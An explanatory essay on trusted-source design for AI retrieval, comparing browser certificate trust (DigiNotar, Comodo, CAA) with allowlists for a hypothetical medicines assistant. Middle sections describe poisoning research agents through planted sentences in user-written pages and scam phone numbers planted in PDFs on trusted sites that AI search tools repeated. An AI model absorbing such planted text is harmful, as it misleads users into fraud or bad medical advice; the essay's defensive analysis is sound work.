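# Designing trusted sources for AI retrieval without single points of failure

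## How browsers and AI systems decide which sources to trust

A trust anchor is a source or key that a computer system accepts without further proof and uses to derive trust in other things. Every system that checks anything needs at least one, because each check relies on something else and the chain has to end somewhere. Reddy and Wallace (2010) defined the term for cryptographic keys in *Trust Anchor Management Requirements*, a memo of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet. In their sense, an anchor represents an authoritative entity with a public key and data that limits the kinds of information for which the entity is authoritative. They add that anchors have "only local significance", meaning that each system has its own set and one system may refuse an anchor that another accepts.

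Web browsers have relied on lists of trust anchors since the 1990s to check that a website is the one it appears to be. AI systems that look things up before answering now do something similar, using lists of websites approved by their operators and, for some content, signed records of its origin. The browser system's long public history of breaches and repairs makes it the natural place for designers of AI systems to look for lessons. Much of it carries over, though it offers little help in judging whether what a site publishes is true.

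### How a browser checks a site

A visitor to a website cannot see whether the machine at the other end belongs to the organisation in the address bar. A browser can check this using a key pair, two mathematically linked numbers. The site's operator keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to anyone who asks. Anyone with the public key can verify a signature made with the private key, but cannot feasibly work out the private key itself. A browser that knows the site's true public key can therefore ask the machine to sign newly generated data and verify the signature, which an impostor without the private key could not produce.

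The browser still has to learn the true public key, which it does using a certificate. *PKIX Certificate and CRL Profile* (Cooper, 2008), the internet standard for certificates, describes them as data structures that bind public keys to subjects. On the web, the subject is normally a domain name, such as a hospital's web address. A certificate authority (CA) is an organisation that signs certificates stating who controls a web address. It first checks that the applicant controls the address, for instance by asking them to put a random value on the site. Anyone can check the signature and expiry date, so the certificate can safely travel over an untrusted network.

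Browsers and operating systems check the authority's own key against a root store, a built-in list of the certificate authorities they accept. Mozilla (2019), which makes Firefox, describes its root store as a set of "root" certificates that it uses as trust anchors. A typical browser accepted between 50 and 150 root authorities in early 2026, according to Barking Iguana's *How Certificates Work* (2026), a technical blog post.

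Authorities almost never sign a website's certificate with their root key, because anyone who stole that key could impersonate any site. They use the root key to sign certificates for intermediate authorities, which then sign the websites' certificates. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit authority, keeps its root keys offline and issues from four intermediates. One of its chains runs from a website's certificate to an intermediate named YR1, then to a newer root, Root YR, and then to an older one, ISRG Root X1. The browser follows this chain, checking each signature with the key one step up, until it reaches a key in its own root store. If it never reaches one, it warns the user. A chain that stops at Root YR has valid signatures, but Let's Encrypt does not expect it to work with any major root store, because none has added that root so far.

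Trust passed down a chain is transitive. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (2026) describes all parties as trusting the root implicitly and the intermediates through it. A browser can therefore come to accept more organisations without any change to its list of trusted roots. In August 2026 the certificate authority SECOM reported such a case on Mozilla's Bugzilla (2026), a public incident tracker. SECOM had used one of its established roots to sign a certificate for a newer root. Several authorities run by another organisation already sat beneath the newer root. Google's Chrome team told SECOM that this signature had brought all of them into the set that Chrome accepts, without prior authorisation.

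### How an AI system looks things up

Without retrieval, a language model answers from what it learned in training, which stops at a cut-off date and can't be traced to particular documents. Retrieval means fetching documents, from a stored collection or the live web, for the model to use in its answer. For a stored collection, the operator gathers documents in advance, splits them into passages and indexes them, and software then picks out the passages closest to each question. On the live web, a search engine finds pages when the question is asked. Either way, software copies the text it finds into the model's context, which is the text the model can take into account at one time. The model then writes an answer and cites the passages it used.

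According to Anthropic's *Web search tool* documentation, its model Claude decides from the question whether to search the live web. Anthropic's servers run the search and return the results, sometimes over several rounds. Each citation in the final answer includes the source's address, its title and up to 150 characters of its text. In newer versions of the tool, Claude also writes and runs code that filters out irrelevant results before they reach its context.

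Suppose that a health service runs an assistant of this kind to answer questions about medicines. It searches 40 listed domains, belonging to regulators, hospitals, medical publishers and charities, and receives 10,000 questions a day (these numbers are illustrative). A patient asks whether ibuprofen is safe to take with warfarin, a blood thinner. The model requests a search, which adds passages from a regulator's leaflet and a hospital's page to its context. It then warns the patient about bleeding and cites both sources.

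An allowlist is a list of the only sources a system may use. Here it filters search results before they enter the model's context. The health service's developers put the 40 domains into a setting called "allowed_domains", and the tool includes results only from those. An entry can be a whole domain or one section of it. If the service kept a stored collection instead, staff would apply the list earlier, when choosing which documents to load.

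A provenance credential is a signed record, attached to content, of who or what made it and how it was changed. The best-known format comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), and *AI Identity* (2026) gives the example of OpenAI embedding such records in images generated by DALL·E 3. Software checks credentials one document at a time, after fetching the document and before the model reads it. This is awkward when somebody else runs the search tool. Anthropic's search tool returns the text of each result to the developer in encrypted form, so a health service that wanted to verify a signature itself would have to fetch the document separately.

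Neither control covers everything that goes into an answer. Claude answers without searching when a question draws on what Anthropic calls stable knowledge, and an allowlist has no effect on those answers. Developers can make the model more likely to search through their instructions to it. A citation to the regulator also does not prove that the regulator's leaflet shaped the advice. *ProvenAI* (2026), which presents a tool for auditing retrieval, distinguishes the documents an answer cites from the documents that its wording was sensitive to.

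### The parallel, part by part

A root store and an allowlist are both short lists, drawn up in advance, that software consults without asking the user, but a root store lets almost every site in while an allowlist keeps almost every site out. The authorities in a root store vouch for other parties, and together they have certified most of the web that people visit. More than 99 per cent of pages in Chrome loaded over HTTPS, the encrypted protocol that depends on certificates, according to HKCERT's *Google will remove secure website indicators in Chrome 117* (2023). The allowlist also depends on the root store. It is a list of names, and the assistant relies on a certificate authority to confirm that it has reached the real hospital. An attacker with a false certificate and a way to divert the assistant's traffic could feed it text under any of the 40 names.

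Certificates and provenance credentials are both signed statements that software can verify, and both depend on the signer being on a list of accepted signers. A certificate belongs to a domain and covers whatever the site serves that day, whereas a credential belongs to a single file and can travel with it. If a charity copied a regulator's leaflet onto its own site, the charity's certificate would secure the connection over which an assistant received the leaflet. The regulator's credential would still be in the file if the charity had preserved it.

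The AI provider is roughly like a browser vendor. *OpenID for European Digital Identity* (2026) observes that users can hardly be expected to know which of the many authorities deserve trust, so browser vendors maintain a vetted list for them. Chrome Root Program's *Frequently Asked Questions* states that Google adds and removes roots "at its sole discretion". Patients can hardly be expected to know which medical websites deserve trust either. But in AI retrieval two organisations share the vendor's job. The provider builds the model and runs the search, and the health service chooses the 40 domains. A mistake in an answer could start with either, but the patient sees only one assistant.

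### Why a genuine source can still be wrong

A certificate states who controls a domain name, but people have long read more into it. Before Let's Encrypt opened to the public, its director wrote in *The CA's Role in Fighting Phishing and Malware* (Aas, 2015) that the basic kind of certificate "says nothing else about a site's content or who runs it". Aas gave several reasons why certificate authorities could not take on more. They have no continuous view of what a site publishes. Content changes much faster than anyone can issue or withdraw certificates, and the harmful part may be a single page. An attacker whom one careful authority turns away can also go to a laxer one.

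Stricter certificates also verify only identity. For an extended validation certificate, the certificate authority checks which legal entity controls the site. CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Extended Validation Guidelines* (2026), the rules of a voluntary body of certificate authorities and browser makers, state that such a certificate is no assurance that its holder is trustworthy, honest or even actively in business.

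Browsers used to show a padlock beside the address of any site with a valid certificate, and the public took it as a sign of safety. TechRadar's *Chrome is ditching its browser security warning* reported that only 11 per cent of participants in Google's 2021 research correctly understood what the lock meant. Google also said that nearly all phishing sites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords, use HTTPS and so displayed the lock too. In 2023 it decided to replace the lock with a neutral settings symbol. People are likely to misread an AI assistant's label "from an approved source" in the same way, and the misreading will probably be worse, because a patient who sees the label on medical advice will naturally think the advice itself has been approved.

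Suppose a hospital's page tells arthritis patients to take methotrexate every day. Doctors prescribe it for arthritis once a week, and a daily dose can kill. The hospital's certificate is valid and its domain is on the list. If the hospital signs its documents, the signature verifies, because the hospital did publish that text. The model summarises the page faithfully and cites it, so the patient gets dangerous advice even though every check passed.

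The only step that bore on truth was someone's decision to put the hospital on the list, which was a judgement about how reliable its pages usually are, with no cryptography to back it up. Aas's objections to certificate authorities as judges of content apply here almost unchanged, since the hospital can alter any page the day after the review, and one bad page can sit among thousands of good ones. Reusing a browser's list does not solve the problem. Chrome's staff warn that their root store suits one purpose, authenticating web servers, and that applications with other needs or risks may want a more tailored arrangement.

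### Two ways for a trust anchor to fail

A trust anchor can vouch for something false, or its loss can stop the system working. In security engineering, integrity means that information is accurate and unaltered, and availability means that a system is running when people need it. In *AI Agents Need Data Integrity*, a 2025 essay on Schneier on Security, the security technologist Bruce Schneier and Davi Ottenheimer argue that designers have neglected integrity. They write that a highly available system that spreads misinformation amplifies risk. The methotrexate page is this kind of integrity failure, and it is easy to miss because the system keeps answering without crashing.

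Losing a trust anchor tends to affect live AI retrieval sooner than it affects browsers. On 8 May 2026, Let's Encrypt stopped issuing certificates for about two and a half hours because of a problem with a cross-signed certificate (Cyber Security News, 2026). Sites that already had certificates could carry on, because a browser can verify a certificate while the authority's issuing service is down. But if a listed publisher's site goes down, an assistant that retrieves text live loses that publisher's text from the next question, unless the health service has kept a copy.

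A search outage can go unnoticed. When Anthropic's search tool hits an error, the API still returns a success code and puts the error inside the response. When a search works but finds no matches, the tool returns an empty list. A program that checks only the success code will record a normal search in both cases, even though the model received no passages.

A single event can also cause both failures. In 2011, intruders breached the Dutch certificate authority DigiNotar and issued false certificates in its name. When browsers stopped accepting DigiNotar's certificates, those of its legitimate customers stopped working too.

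Guarding against one kind of failure can make another more likely. Chrome's engineers favour short-lived certificates, partly because they limit how long a wrongly issued one can do harm. But sites must then renew more often, so a long outage at a certificate authority would take its customers offline sooner. Chrome Root Program (2026), the current rulebook for authorities, addresses both concerns. It will cap each authority at two root certificates from September 2027 to reduce the attack surface, and it urges authorities not to rely heavily on particular intermediate certificates, which "could be single points of failure".

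The health service faces the same tension when it decides how long its list should be. Suppose, for illustration, that each listed domain has a 1 per cent chance in any year of carrying planted or dangerously wrong text, and that these chances are independent. (In reality they are not, because medical sites copy from one another.) The chance that at least one of *n* domains carries such text is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 33 per cent for 40 domains and just under 10 per cent for 10. A shorter list lowers this risk, but it can leave a topic with only one source. If a single publisher is the only listed source on children's doses, and 8 per cent of questions concern them, the assistant has no listed source for 800 questions each day that the publisher's site is down.

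## Limiting what each trusted source can vouch for

Shortening the list of trusted sources is one way to reduce the harm a bad source can do. Another is to keep the source but limit what the system trusts it to vouch for. Browser makers were slow to adopt the second method. For most of the web's history, a certificate authority in a browser's root store could sign certificates for any site, and two breaches in 2011 showed how an intruder could abuse that power.

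### Any authority could sign for any site

In 2011, a browser checking a hospital's certificate did little more than follow the signatures up to a root in its store. It did not check whether the authority at the top had ever dealt with the hospital, or even worked in the same country. Even if the hospital had bought its certificate from the most careful authority, browsers would have accepted a second certificate for the same address from any other authority in the store. An attacker could pick whichever authority was easiest to break into or deceive, so the weakest one set the level of security for every site. *DigiNotar breach leads to grave security concerns* (2011), a statement from the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom, put the number of companies in the system in the hundreds.

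Reddy and Wallace's definition of a trust anchor included data that limits what the anchor is authoritative for. Root stores made little use of such data, mostly recording only whether an authority could vouch for websites, email or software.

### The DigiNotar breach

DigiNotar began in 1998 as a venture of Dutch notaries. By 2011 it sold ordinary website certificates, certificates for electronic signatures with the legal force of handwritten ones, and certificates for PKIoverheid, the Dutch state's system for securing government websites and data traffic. On 30 August 2011 it asked the security firm Fox-IT to investigate a break-in that had started more than ten weeks earlier. Fox-IT's final report, *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), gives the fullest account of the break-in.

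The intruder entered through DigiNotar's public web servers on 17 June and moved from there into the office network. The certificate servers stood in a guarded room and could not be reached directly from the internet. But the firewall had many exceptions, and on 1 July the intruder tunnelled through it via machines they already controlled and could then operate the certificate servers by remote desktop. SiliconANGLE (2011), summarising Fox-IT's interim findings, reported that all these servers belonged to one Windows domain, so a single administrator account with a weak password gave access to all of them.

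Control of a server was not enough to issue a certificate, because DigiNotar kept its signing keys in a separate hardware device and staff had to activate each key with a smartcard. The company had almost no records of when staff had activated the keys. But Fox-IT noticed that some servers had been automatically producing signed lists of revoked certificates, which requires an active key, so the intruder had an opportunity to use those keys too.

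The intruder first tried to issue false certificates on 2 July, but did not succeed until 10 July. Fox-IT identified 531 false certificates under 53 names, including Google, Facebook, Skype, the CIA, Mossad, MI6 and the anonymity network Tor. Seven of the names imitated other certificate authorities. The real total is unknown, because DigiNotar stored its logs on the compromised servers and the intruder had tampered with the logs. Suspicious entries were some evidence of misuse, but a lack of them did not show that there had been none.

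DigiNotar discovered the problem on 19 July, after staff repaired a routine test that compared issued certificates with office records. It revoked the false certificates it knew of and by the end of the month believed it had contained the incident, but it had missed a false certificate that covered Gmail and other Google services.

To use that certificate, somebody also had to divert people's traffic to a machine posing as Google. Fox-IT thought the most likely method was to flood name servers, which translate web addresses into network addresses, with forged answers. Many browsers check with the issuing authority that a certificate is still valid, so the attack left a trace at DigiNotar. Between 30 July and 29 August, DigiNotar's server confirmed the Google certificate 654,313 times, to 298,140 network addresses. About 95 per cent of the requests came from Iran. Most of a sample of the rest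 came from relays, such as Tor, that hide a user's location. The number of addresses only roughly indicates the number of victims, since several people can share one address and some older browsers never made the check. Whoever ran the attack could probably read victims' email and steal the login cookies that open a mailbox. They could then have used the mailbox to reset passwords on other services.

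Most browsers accepted the certificate, but Chrome showed a warning because Google had built in a check that accepted certificates for its own sites only from particular signers. On 28 August a Gmail user in Iran posted the warning on a Google help forum. DigiNotar revoked the certificate the next day, 41 days after it had first found false certificates on its systems.

### Why the Dutch state could not drop DigiNotar at once

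Browser makers acted within days. Mozilla's *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* (2011) gave three reasons for removing DigiNotar: it had not told Mozilla about the breach, nobody knew how many false certificates existed, and attackers were already using them. But Mozilla's first update exempted the certificates that DigiNotar issued for the Dutch state. The government had asked for this exemption, and its computer emergency team had judged that DigiNotar issued these certificates separately and that the breach had not affected them.

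The state had little basis for that confidence. *De zaak 'DigiNotar'* (Dirkx, 2012), a review by the government's audit service, found that officials had assumed DigiNotar's systems were separate and had relied heavily on an outside auditor's approval. They had no list of which public bodies held DigiNotar certificates and did not know what those bodies used them for. On 2 September, Fox-IT reported that it could not rule out false government certificates. The government withdrew its assurance, and Mozilla ended the exemption.

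Microsoft's response was more awkward for the Dutch because it planned an update for Tuesday 6 September that would block every DigiNotar certificate on Windows. A person who meets a blocked certificate sees a warning, but two computers exchanging data may stop communicating. Officials feared the block would disrupt tax payments, court documents, police systems and benefits. According to the *Evaluatie van de rijkscrisisorganisatie tijdens de DigiNotar-crisis*, by the Dutch justice inspectorate (Inspectie Veiligheid en Justitie), officials thought they would lose public trust if they called the certificates safe and Microsoft then blocked them, but might cause the disruption themselves if they called them unsafe.

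They asked Microsoft to wait. Microsoft worried that this would make it look slower than its competitors, but agreed on the morning of 5 September. The Dutch government's *Informatie- en communicatietechnologie (ICT)* (2011), a letter from ministers to parliament, confirms that the update went out automatically to the rest of the world on 6 September and to the Netherlands on 13 September. During that week, Dutch Windows users were protected only if they installed the update by hand.

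The extra week was not enough for everybody. Lawyers alone had about 13,000 certificates to replace, and the bar association decided to exchange paper documents with the courts instead. Some organisations manually blocked the update to gain time. DigiNotar went bankrupt on 20 September, and the last of its government certificates became invalid on 28 September. DigiNotar was a small authority, and Symantec, which browsers phased out in 2018, had far more customers.

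Limiting which sites DigiNotar could sign for would have protected Gmail users in Iran, but it would not have helped the Dutch state, which needed DigiNotar's certificates for services that any sensible limit would have allowed.

### Comodo's reseller

Comodo's breach, five months before DigiNotar's became public, was a failure of delegated trust. Comodo let partner firms check certificate applicants and issued certificates on their approval. On 15 March 2011 an attacker used a partner's stolen username and password to obtain nine certificates for sites including Gmail, Skype and the login pages of Yahoo and Microsoft. DW's *Compromised connections* (2011) identified the partner as an Italian firm, GlobalTrust. Comodo (2011) traced the incident to a single user account at that firm.

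Comodo caught the false certificates within hours, revoked them and told the browser makers, and Mozilla kept Comodo in its root store. But the design had given a reseller's password the same power to issue certificates as Comodo itself. Mozilla's *Comodo Certificate Issue* (2011) reported that the nine certificates were issued directly from one of Comodo's roots, with no intermediate certificate. If each partner had had its own intermediate, browsers could have blocked one partner without affecting the others. Instead, they had to block the false certificates individually or reject everything the root had signed.

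### Name constraints and CAA records

A name constraint is a field in an authority's certificate that lists the domain names for which the authority may, or may not, sign. When a browser follows a chain, it compares the name on the website's certificate with the constraints on the authorities above it. If an intermediate's certificate permits only names ending in .nl, the browser rejects a certificate that the intermediate signs for google.com, even though the signature is genuine. The limit also applies to any authority beneath the intermediate, which can narrow it but not widen it.

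An authority limited to .nl can still sign a false certificate for any Dutch hospital or ministry with a .nl address. Such constraints also suit only authorities with a defined set of customers, such as a government, because a commercial authority's next customer may have any domain name. A browser maker can also impose a limit on an authority that did not ask for one. After an intermediate under the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI signed unauthorised certificates for Google's domains in 2013, Chrome accepted ANSSI's signatures only for French domains.

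A constraint written into a certificate applies only to chains that include that certificate. If another authority has signed the same key without the constraint, a browser can use that chain instead. Mozilla faced a similar problem with DigiNotar. Deleting the root was not enough because browsers could still accept DigiNotar's certificates if another authority had cross-signed them, so Mozilla kept the root on file and marked it as distrusted (Mozilla, 2011).

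Certification Authority Authorization (CAA) lets a site owner limit which authorities may sign for its domain. The owner publishes a record naming them in the domain name system, the internet's directory of addresses. A hospital that uses Let's Encrypt, for example, would name letsencrypt.org. Since September 2017, the CA/Browser Forum's rules have required every authority to check for this record before signing and to refuse if it names only other authorities. If a domain has no record, any authority may sign for it. Infosecurity Magazine's *DNS infrastructure reform needed to prevent future certificate fraud, says Comodo CEO* reported that Comodo's chief executive responded to the 2011 breach by calling for reform of the domain name system. Two Comodo employees wrote the first CAA standard, which appeared in 2013.

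CAA would probably have stopped the Comodo attack if Google, Yahoo and the other targets had published records and Comodo's central system had checked them, because the attacker controlled only a reseller's account. It would not have stopped DigiNotar's intruder, who had full control of the servers that would have done the checking. Browsers do not check CAA records, so a certificate issued in violation of a record still works. The records also cover only domain names, not IP addresses such as Cloudflare's 1.1.1.1, for which the Croatian authority Fina wrongly issued certificates.

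Chrome's special rule for Google's sites, a technique called pinning, did work against a compromised authority because the browser itself enforced it. But pinning is hard to maintain, because somebody has to write each site's permitted signers into the browser's code and change them whenever the site changes supplier. Mozilla's Daniel Veditz, replying to comments on its DigiNotar announcement, wrote that "hardcoding doesn't scale". Upkeep is much easier for an organisation with 40 sources than for a browser maker with the whole web to cover.

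### Writing a scope for a medical source

A list of whole domains gives AI retrieval the same weakness that browsers had in 2011. Once the health service lists its 40 trusted domains, text from any of them can determine the answer to any question. A charity's article about living with arthritis can supply a methotrexate dose, and the model may use it instead of the regulator's leaflet because its wording is closer to the patient's question.

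A source's scope is the set of subjects, pages, content types and dates for which the system accepts that source. The system treats the source as unlisted for anything outside that scope. Three entries for the medicines assistant might look like this (the sites and details are illustrative).

| Source | Subjects | Pages | Content types | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines regulator | Doses, interactions, side effects and warnings for licensed medicines | /leaflets/ and /safety-alerts/, but not /consultations/ | Approved leaflets and official alerts | Current version only |
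| Hospital | Blood tests, clinic arrangements, preparing for an operation | /patients/medicines/, but not /research/ or /events/ | Patient leaflets with a named clinical reviewer | Reviewed within two years |
| Arthritis charity | Daily life with arthritis, such as travelling with injections | /living-with-arthritis/, but not /forum/ | Staff articles, without readers' comments | Reviewed within three years |

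The subject limit is the most useful limit and the hardest to apply. Under these entries, the hospital page that wrongly tells patients to take methotrexate every day could not be used to answer a question about doses, because only the regulator is trusted on doses. But while a browser can compare google.com with .nl exactly, deciding whether a question concerns doses or blood tests takes judgement, and many questions concern both. A hospital page about blood tests may also mention that patients take their tablets daily. If the search returns that passage for a question about blood tests, the model can still repeat the dose. So the subject limit has to cover what an answer takes from a page, as well as which pages the search returns.

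Page limits are exact and easy to apply, and Anthropic's search tool already accepts a section of a site as a list entry. They keep out a forum where anybody can post, but they do not help once an attacker controls the hospital's publishing system, because the attacker can put a page anywhere on the site. Each entry should also name the exact host, because a rule that matches a whole domain may include every subdomain, such as an old events site that nobody maintains.

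Content types matter because one folder can hold several kinds of text. The regulator might publish a company's submission beside its own approved leaflet, and the submission may argue for a dose that the regulator later rejected.

Date limits deal with old advice but offer little protection against planted text, since whoever controls a page usually controls its date. For a regulator, "current version" is a better rule than an age limit, because a ten-year-old leaflet may still be in force and one from last month may already have been replaced. The entry itself should also expire. If nobody renews the hospital's scope after a year, the system should stop using the hospital until somebody does.

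Another kind of limit, modelled on CAA, would be set by the source. A regulator could publish a list of the sites that may reproduce its leaflets, and the health service could refuse copies from anywhere else. As with CAA, this would protect patients only if the people who run the assistant checked and obeyed the list.

Narrow scopes can leave a subject with only one source, or none. The health service can find these gaps by making a table with a row for each subject and a column for each of its 40 sources, and marking which subjects each source can vouch for. A row with one mark shows a single point of failure, such as the lone publisher on children's doses. Each column shows which subjects would suffer if the service had to drop that source, which is the information the Dutch government had to assemble about DigiNotar over a weekend.

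### What scopes do to the odds

In the earlier illustration, each of the 40 sources had a 1 per cent yearly risk of going bad, independently of the others, so the chance of at least one going bad in a year was 33 per cent. If any source can decide any answer, every subject the assistant covers carries that risk. If only three sources can vouch for claims about warfarin, only those three can corrupt an answer about it, and the risk falls to 1 − 0.99³, or about 3 per cent.

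Scopes limit how many answers a compromised source can affect, though they don't make any site harder to break into. Suppose an assistant covers 20 subjects, gets 500 questions a day on each, and is allowed to use three sources for each subject. That makes 60 permissions spread over 40 sources, or 1.5 subjects per source on average. An average source, if compromised, could then affect 750 questions a day, whereas without scopes it could affect any of the 10,000.

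Some sources are far from the average. A regulator would probably have permission to speak on all 20 subjects, so its compromise would still expose every question. Limiting scope gives almost no protection in that case, and the health service would need some other safeguard.

The assumption that every source carries the same risk is also doubtful. Suppose 39 of the sites are well run and each has a 0.5 per cent yearly chance of compromise, while the last is neglected and has a 20 per cent chance. The average is still about 1 per cent, and the chance of at least one compromise is about 34 per cent, almost the same as before. But removing the neglected site cuts the chance of at least one compromise to about 18 per cent. Attackers look for such sites. The intruder at DigiNotar, for example, found a company with weak passwords and no working alarm. Assuming a uniform 1 per cent risk therefore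 makes adding sources look safer than it is.

The least realistic assumption is that sources fail independently. Fox-IT found a signature in a script on a DigiNotar server that investigators had also found after the Comodo breach, which suggests the same intruder was behind both. In September 2011 the hacker claimed to have broken into four more certificate authorities. Medical sites share hosting companies and publishing software as well as text, so a single event could make several of them wrong at once (a common-cause failure).

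Links of this kind make a compromise less likely in any given year but more damaging when it happens. If all 40 sources always failed together, the chance of at least one compromise in a year would be 1 per cent, compared with 33 per cent if they failed independently, but that one event would compromise every source. For warfarin, the chance that all three permitted sources fail in the same year is one in a million if they are independent and one in a hundred if they always fail together. A health service that chose three hospitals using the same web supplier could be much closer to the second figure, and the shared supplier would not appear in its grid of subjects, which would still show three separate marks.

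## Checking a site before listing it

Scopes limit how many answers a compromised source can affect, but someone still has to judge how likely each site is to be compromised. In the earlier illustration, dropping one neglected site from a list of 40 nearly halved the yearly chance of a compromise, so such sites are worth finding before they are listed. A reviewer can start by asking who can publish text under the site's name. Besides the site's own staff, this may include anyone who can leave a comment or upload a file, or who has taken over an old web address.

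### Pages that anyone can edit

Many respected sites publish text by people they know nothing about. Anyone can reply to a Reddit thread, edit most Wikipedia articles or post on a charity's forum, and a search tool returns that text along with everything else on the site.

In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) tested three open-source agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, which turn one question into many web searches and write a report with citations. They gave the agents 176 questions on 11 topics, such as cancelling a cable subscription or choosing antivirus software. Eight platforms that publish users' own material, including Reddit, YouTube, Facebook and Wikipedia, supplied between 16.7 and 23.4 per cent of the pages that the agents retrieved. The agents also repeatedly retrieved the same pages for different questions.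 OmniThink retrieved one YouTube video for 11 questions about comparing products.

An attacker therefore only needs to guess which pages tend to come up for a topic, not how a person will word a question. To test this without putting false text on the web, the researchers intercepted search results on their way to the agent. For each topic, they picked the user-written page the agent had retrieved most often. Whenever that page came up, their software added about 13 words to the search engine's extract, recommending a product or business that did not exist.

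| Agent | Runs in which the agent received the altered extract | Reports that cited the page | Reports that named the invented product | Reports that named it, counting only runs that received the extract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 60.6% | 30.7% | 50.6% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 55.2% | 37.1% | 48.6% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 34.4% | 21.7% | 37.8% |

Adding one sentence to one page got an invented product into between a fifth and just over a third of all reports. (The paper's abstract gives 38 to 51 per cent, which matches the last column and so leaves out runs in which the page never came up.) The researchers also gave the agents whole Reddit threads, with a longer addition at the end of up to three of them. The added text made up at most 4 per cent of what the agents retrieved, but agents that received it still named the product in 30 to 53 per cent of reports.

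These rates may not hold for the best current systems. The agents wrote their reports with GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The researchers could not attack commercial agents without planting false text on the live web, so they could only count those agents' citations. User-written pages made up 12.1 per cent of the citations from Google's Gemini Deep Research and 0.4 per cent of those from OpenAI's equivalent, so the choice of provider matters a good deal.

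The topic matters too. Hardly any user-written page came up twice in the group of questions about weight-loss supplements, and the researchers suggest that health authorities' sites dominate those results. This is only partly reassuring for a medicines assistant. After an early draft of the paper appeared, moderators of a Reddit community on medical supplements recognised that people were already targeting their community in this way. The researchers then ran 460 questions adapted from such communities, mostly about substances with little good evidence for them. Co-STORM received the altered text in 99 runs and mentioned a non-existent compound in 46, or 10 per cent of all the questions.

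Blocking the eight platforms stops the attack on those platforms, and in tests it lowered scores for report quality and source variety only slightly. Zhang and colleagues ran Co-STORM on all 176 questions with and without the block. The average number of sources per question fell from 12.5 to 10.2 because the agent didn't search more to replace the missing pages. An automated grader's score for the reports fell from 4.30 to 4.26 out of five, and a measure of source variety fell from 0.604 to 0.585. The researchers warn that neither measure is very sensitive to the loss of first-hand accounts, and they tested the block on only one agent.

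The health service would probably lose almost nothing on questions about doses, since it wants those answers from the regulator anyway. It would lose more on questions about daily life with arthritis, where other patients often know things that no leaflet covers.

Catching planted text after retrieval looks much harder. One standard filter discards text that a language model rates as improbable, because some older attacks used garbled strings of words. The researchers' planted text was more fluent than genuine posts, so this filter would have discarded the genuine posts and kept the planted text. Comparing finished reports did not help either, because an altered report was more similar to its clean version than two clean reports on the same topic were to each other. The health service therefore has a strong reason to decide in advance which pages it will accept.

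### Files planted on trusted sites

Strangers can still add text to a site with closed comments if it accepts uploads or if they break into its publishing software. Scammers have used both methods to spread false customer service numbers, and AI search tools have repeated those numbers.

In July 2025, the security firm ZeroFox reported in *SEO Poisoning Is Abusing LLMs* that analysts searching for a travel company's contact details found a PDF with a false phone number among the first results. The PDF was on the University of Michigan's file-sharing service, where dozens of similar files naming companies in several industries had appeared within 24 hours. ZeroFox found others on web addresses belonging to an Alzheimer's research centre at Washington University in St. Louis and to Pennsylvania's gambling regulator. ZeroFox believes that chatbots such as Gemini and Copilot score sources partly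 by their domain and so give extra weight to government and university addresses.

In December 2025 Aurascape, which also sells security products, reported a similar campaign against airline customers. When its researchers asked an AI assistant for the official Emirates reservations number, the assistant gave them the number of a scam call centre and presented it as official. A question about booking with British Airways produced the same number. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above ordinary search results, listed several false Emirates numbers along with booking instructions. The scammers had put files on compromised government and university sites and filled YouTube descriptions and Yelp reviews with the same numbers. In several tests the assistant gave the correct number but still drew on pages containing false ones, so a correct answer is weak evidence that its sources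 are accurate.

Both companies profit from concern about such attacks, but others have found the same thing. *Dial F for Fraud*, by Graphika, a firm that investigates online manipulation, describes false support numbers for Apple Pay, Venmo and Cash App in PDFs on compromised government and educational subdomains. It reports that AI search features repeated some of these numbers. The OECD's *Google AI Overviews Directs Users to Scam Phone Numbers* (2025), an incident database entry with an AI-written summary, records victims' reports of losing money.

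How often this happens is unclear. The technology news site Gizmodo could not reproduce Aurascape's result. Perplexity, one of the assistants Aurascape had tested, refused to give any Emirates number and sent Gizmodo's reporter to the airline's website. Moneywise reported that Google told WIRED its protections are "highly effective at keeping scams out of AI Overviews".

An allowlist would have let these files in if it covered the universities' whole domains, as a health service's list might in order to include a medical school.

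### Rating how hard it is to plant text

Forums and official leaflets differ partly in how hard it is for an outsider to get text into them. Mochizuki and Noguchi (2026), in *Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes*, call this the content-injection barrier and give it three main levels. The barrier is low where people can publish or edit freely, as on social media or their own websites. It is medium for publishers such as newspapers and companies, which have an editorial process but may have biases or interests. It is high for government and academic publishers, whose authors have to be neutral and whose pages the researchers consider difficult to manipulate.

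The study was about politics, so the researchers also counted the official sites of the party in question and those of its rivals as two separate groups. Two AI models sorted the publishers using each page's address and domain registration data, and the researchers settled any disagreements by hand.

They applied these categories to the sources that three AI search systems cited. They asked each system 33 questions about each of 13 parties in the United States and Japan, repeating the questions for three imaginary users with different political views, and collected 3,861 answers. At most 0.1 per cent of GPT-5's citations were to low-barrier sources, and 67 per cent of its American citations were to the party's own site. Gemini 2.5 Flash took 12.9 per cent of its American citations and 17.2 per cent of its Japanese ones from low-barrier sources. Claude Sonnet 4 took 59 per cent of its American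 citations from medium-barrier sources. The imaginary user's politics made almost no difference.

The researchers collected these answers in May 2026, but all three models date from 2025 and now have successors, so the percentages are a poor guide to what a buyer would get today. But anyone can repeat the method on a new model. A health service choosing a provider could put a few hundred medicines questions to each candidate and count how many citations fall at each level.

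The ratings apply to a publisher as a whole and don't account for differences between its pages, a serious weakness that the researchers partly acknowledge. The false phone numbers on the Alzheimer's centre's site would count as high-barrier content, although the scammers evidently had little trouble putting them there. Attackers choose such sites for their good reputations, so a high rating can indicate which sites they will try hardest to use.

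It would be safer to rate the pages that a list entry covers and give the entry the lowest of those ratings. An entry for the arthritis charity's whole domain would then have a low barrier, because the domain includes a forum. An entry for only the staff articles, without readers' comments, would have a medium barrier.

### Web addresses that change hands

Somebody can also take over part of an organisation's address without breaking into anything. Organisations often give a short project, such as a conference or a fundraising run, its own subdomain and rent space for it from a hosting company. If they later stop renting the space but forget to delete the record that points the subdomain there, another customer of the hosting company may be able to claim the subdomain and publish under the organisation's name. That customer can usually get a valid certificate too, because they control the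 subdomain.

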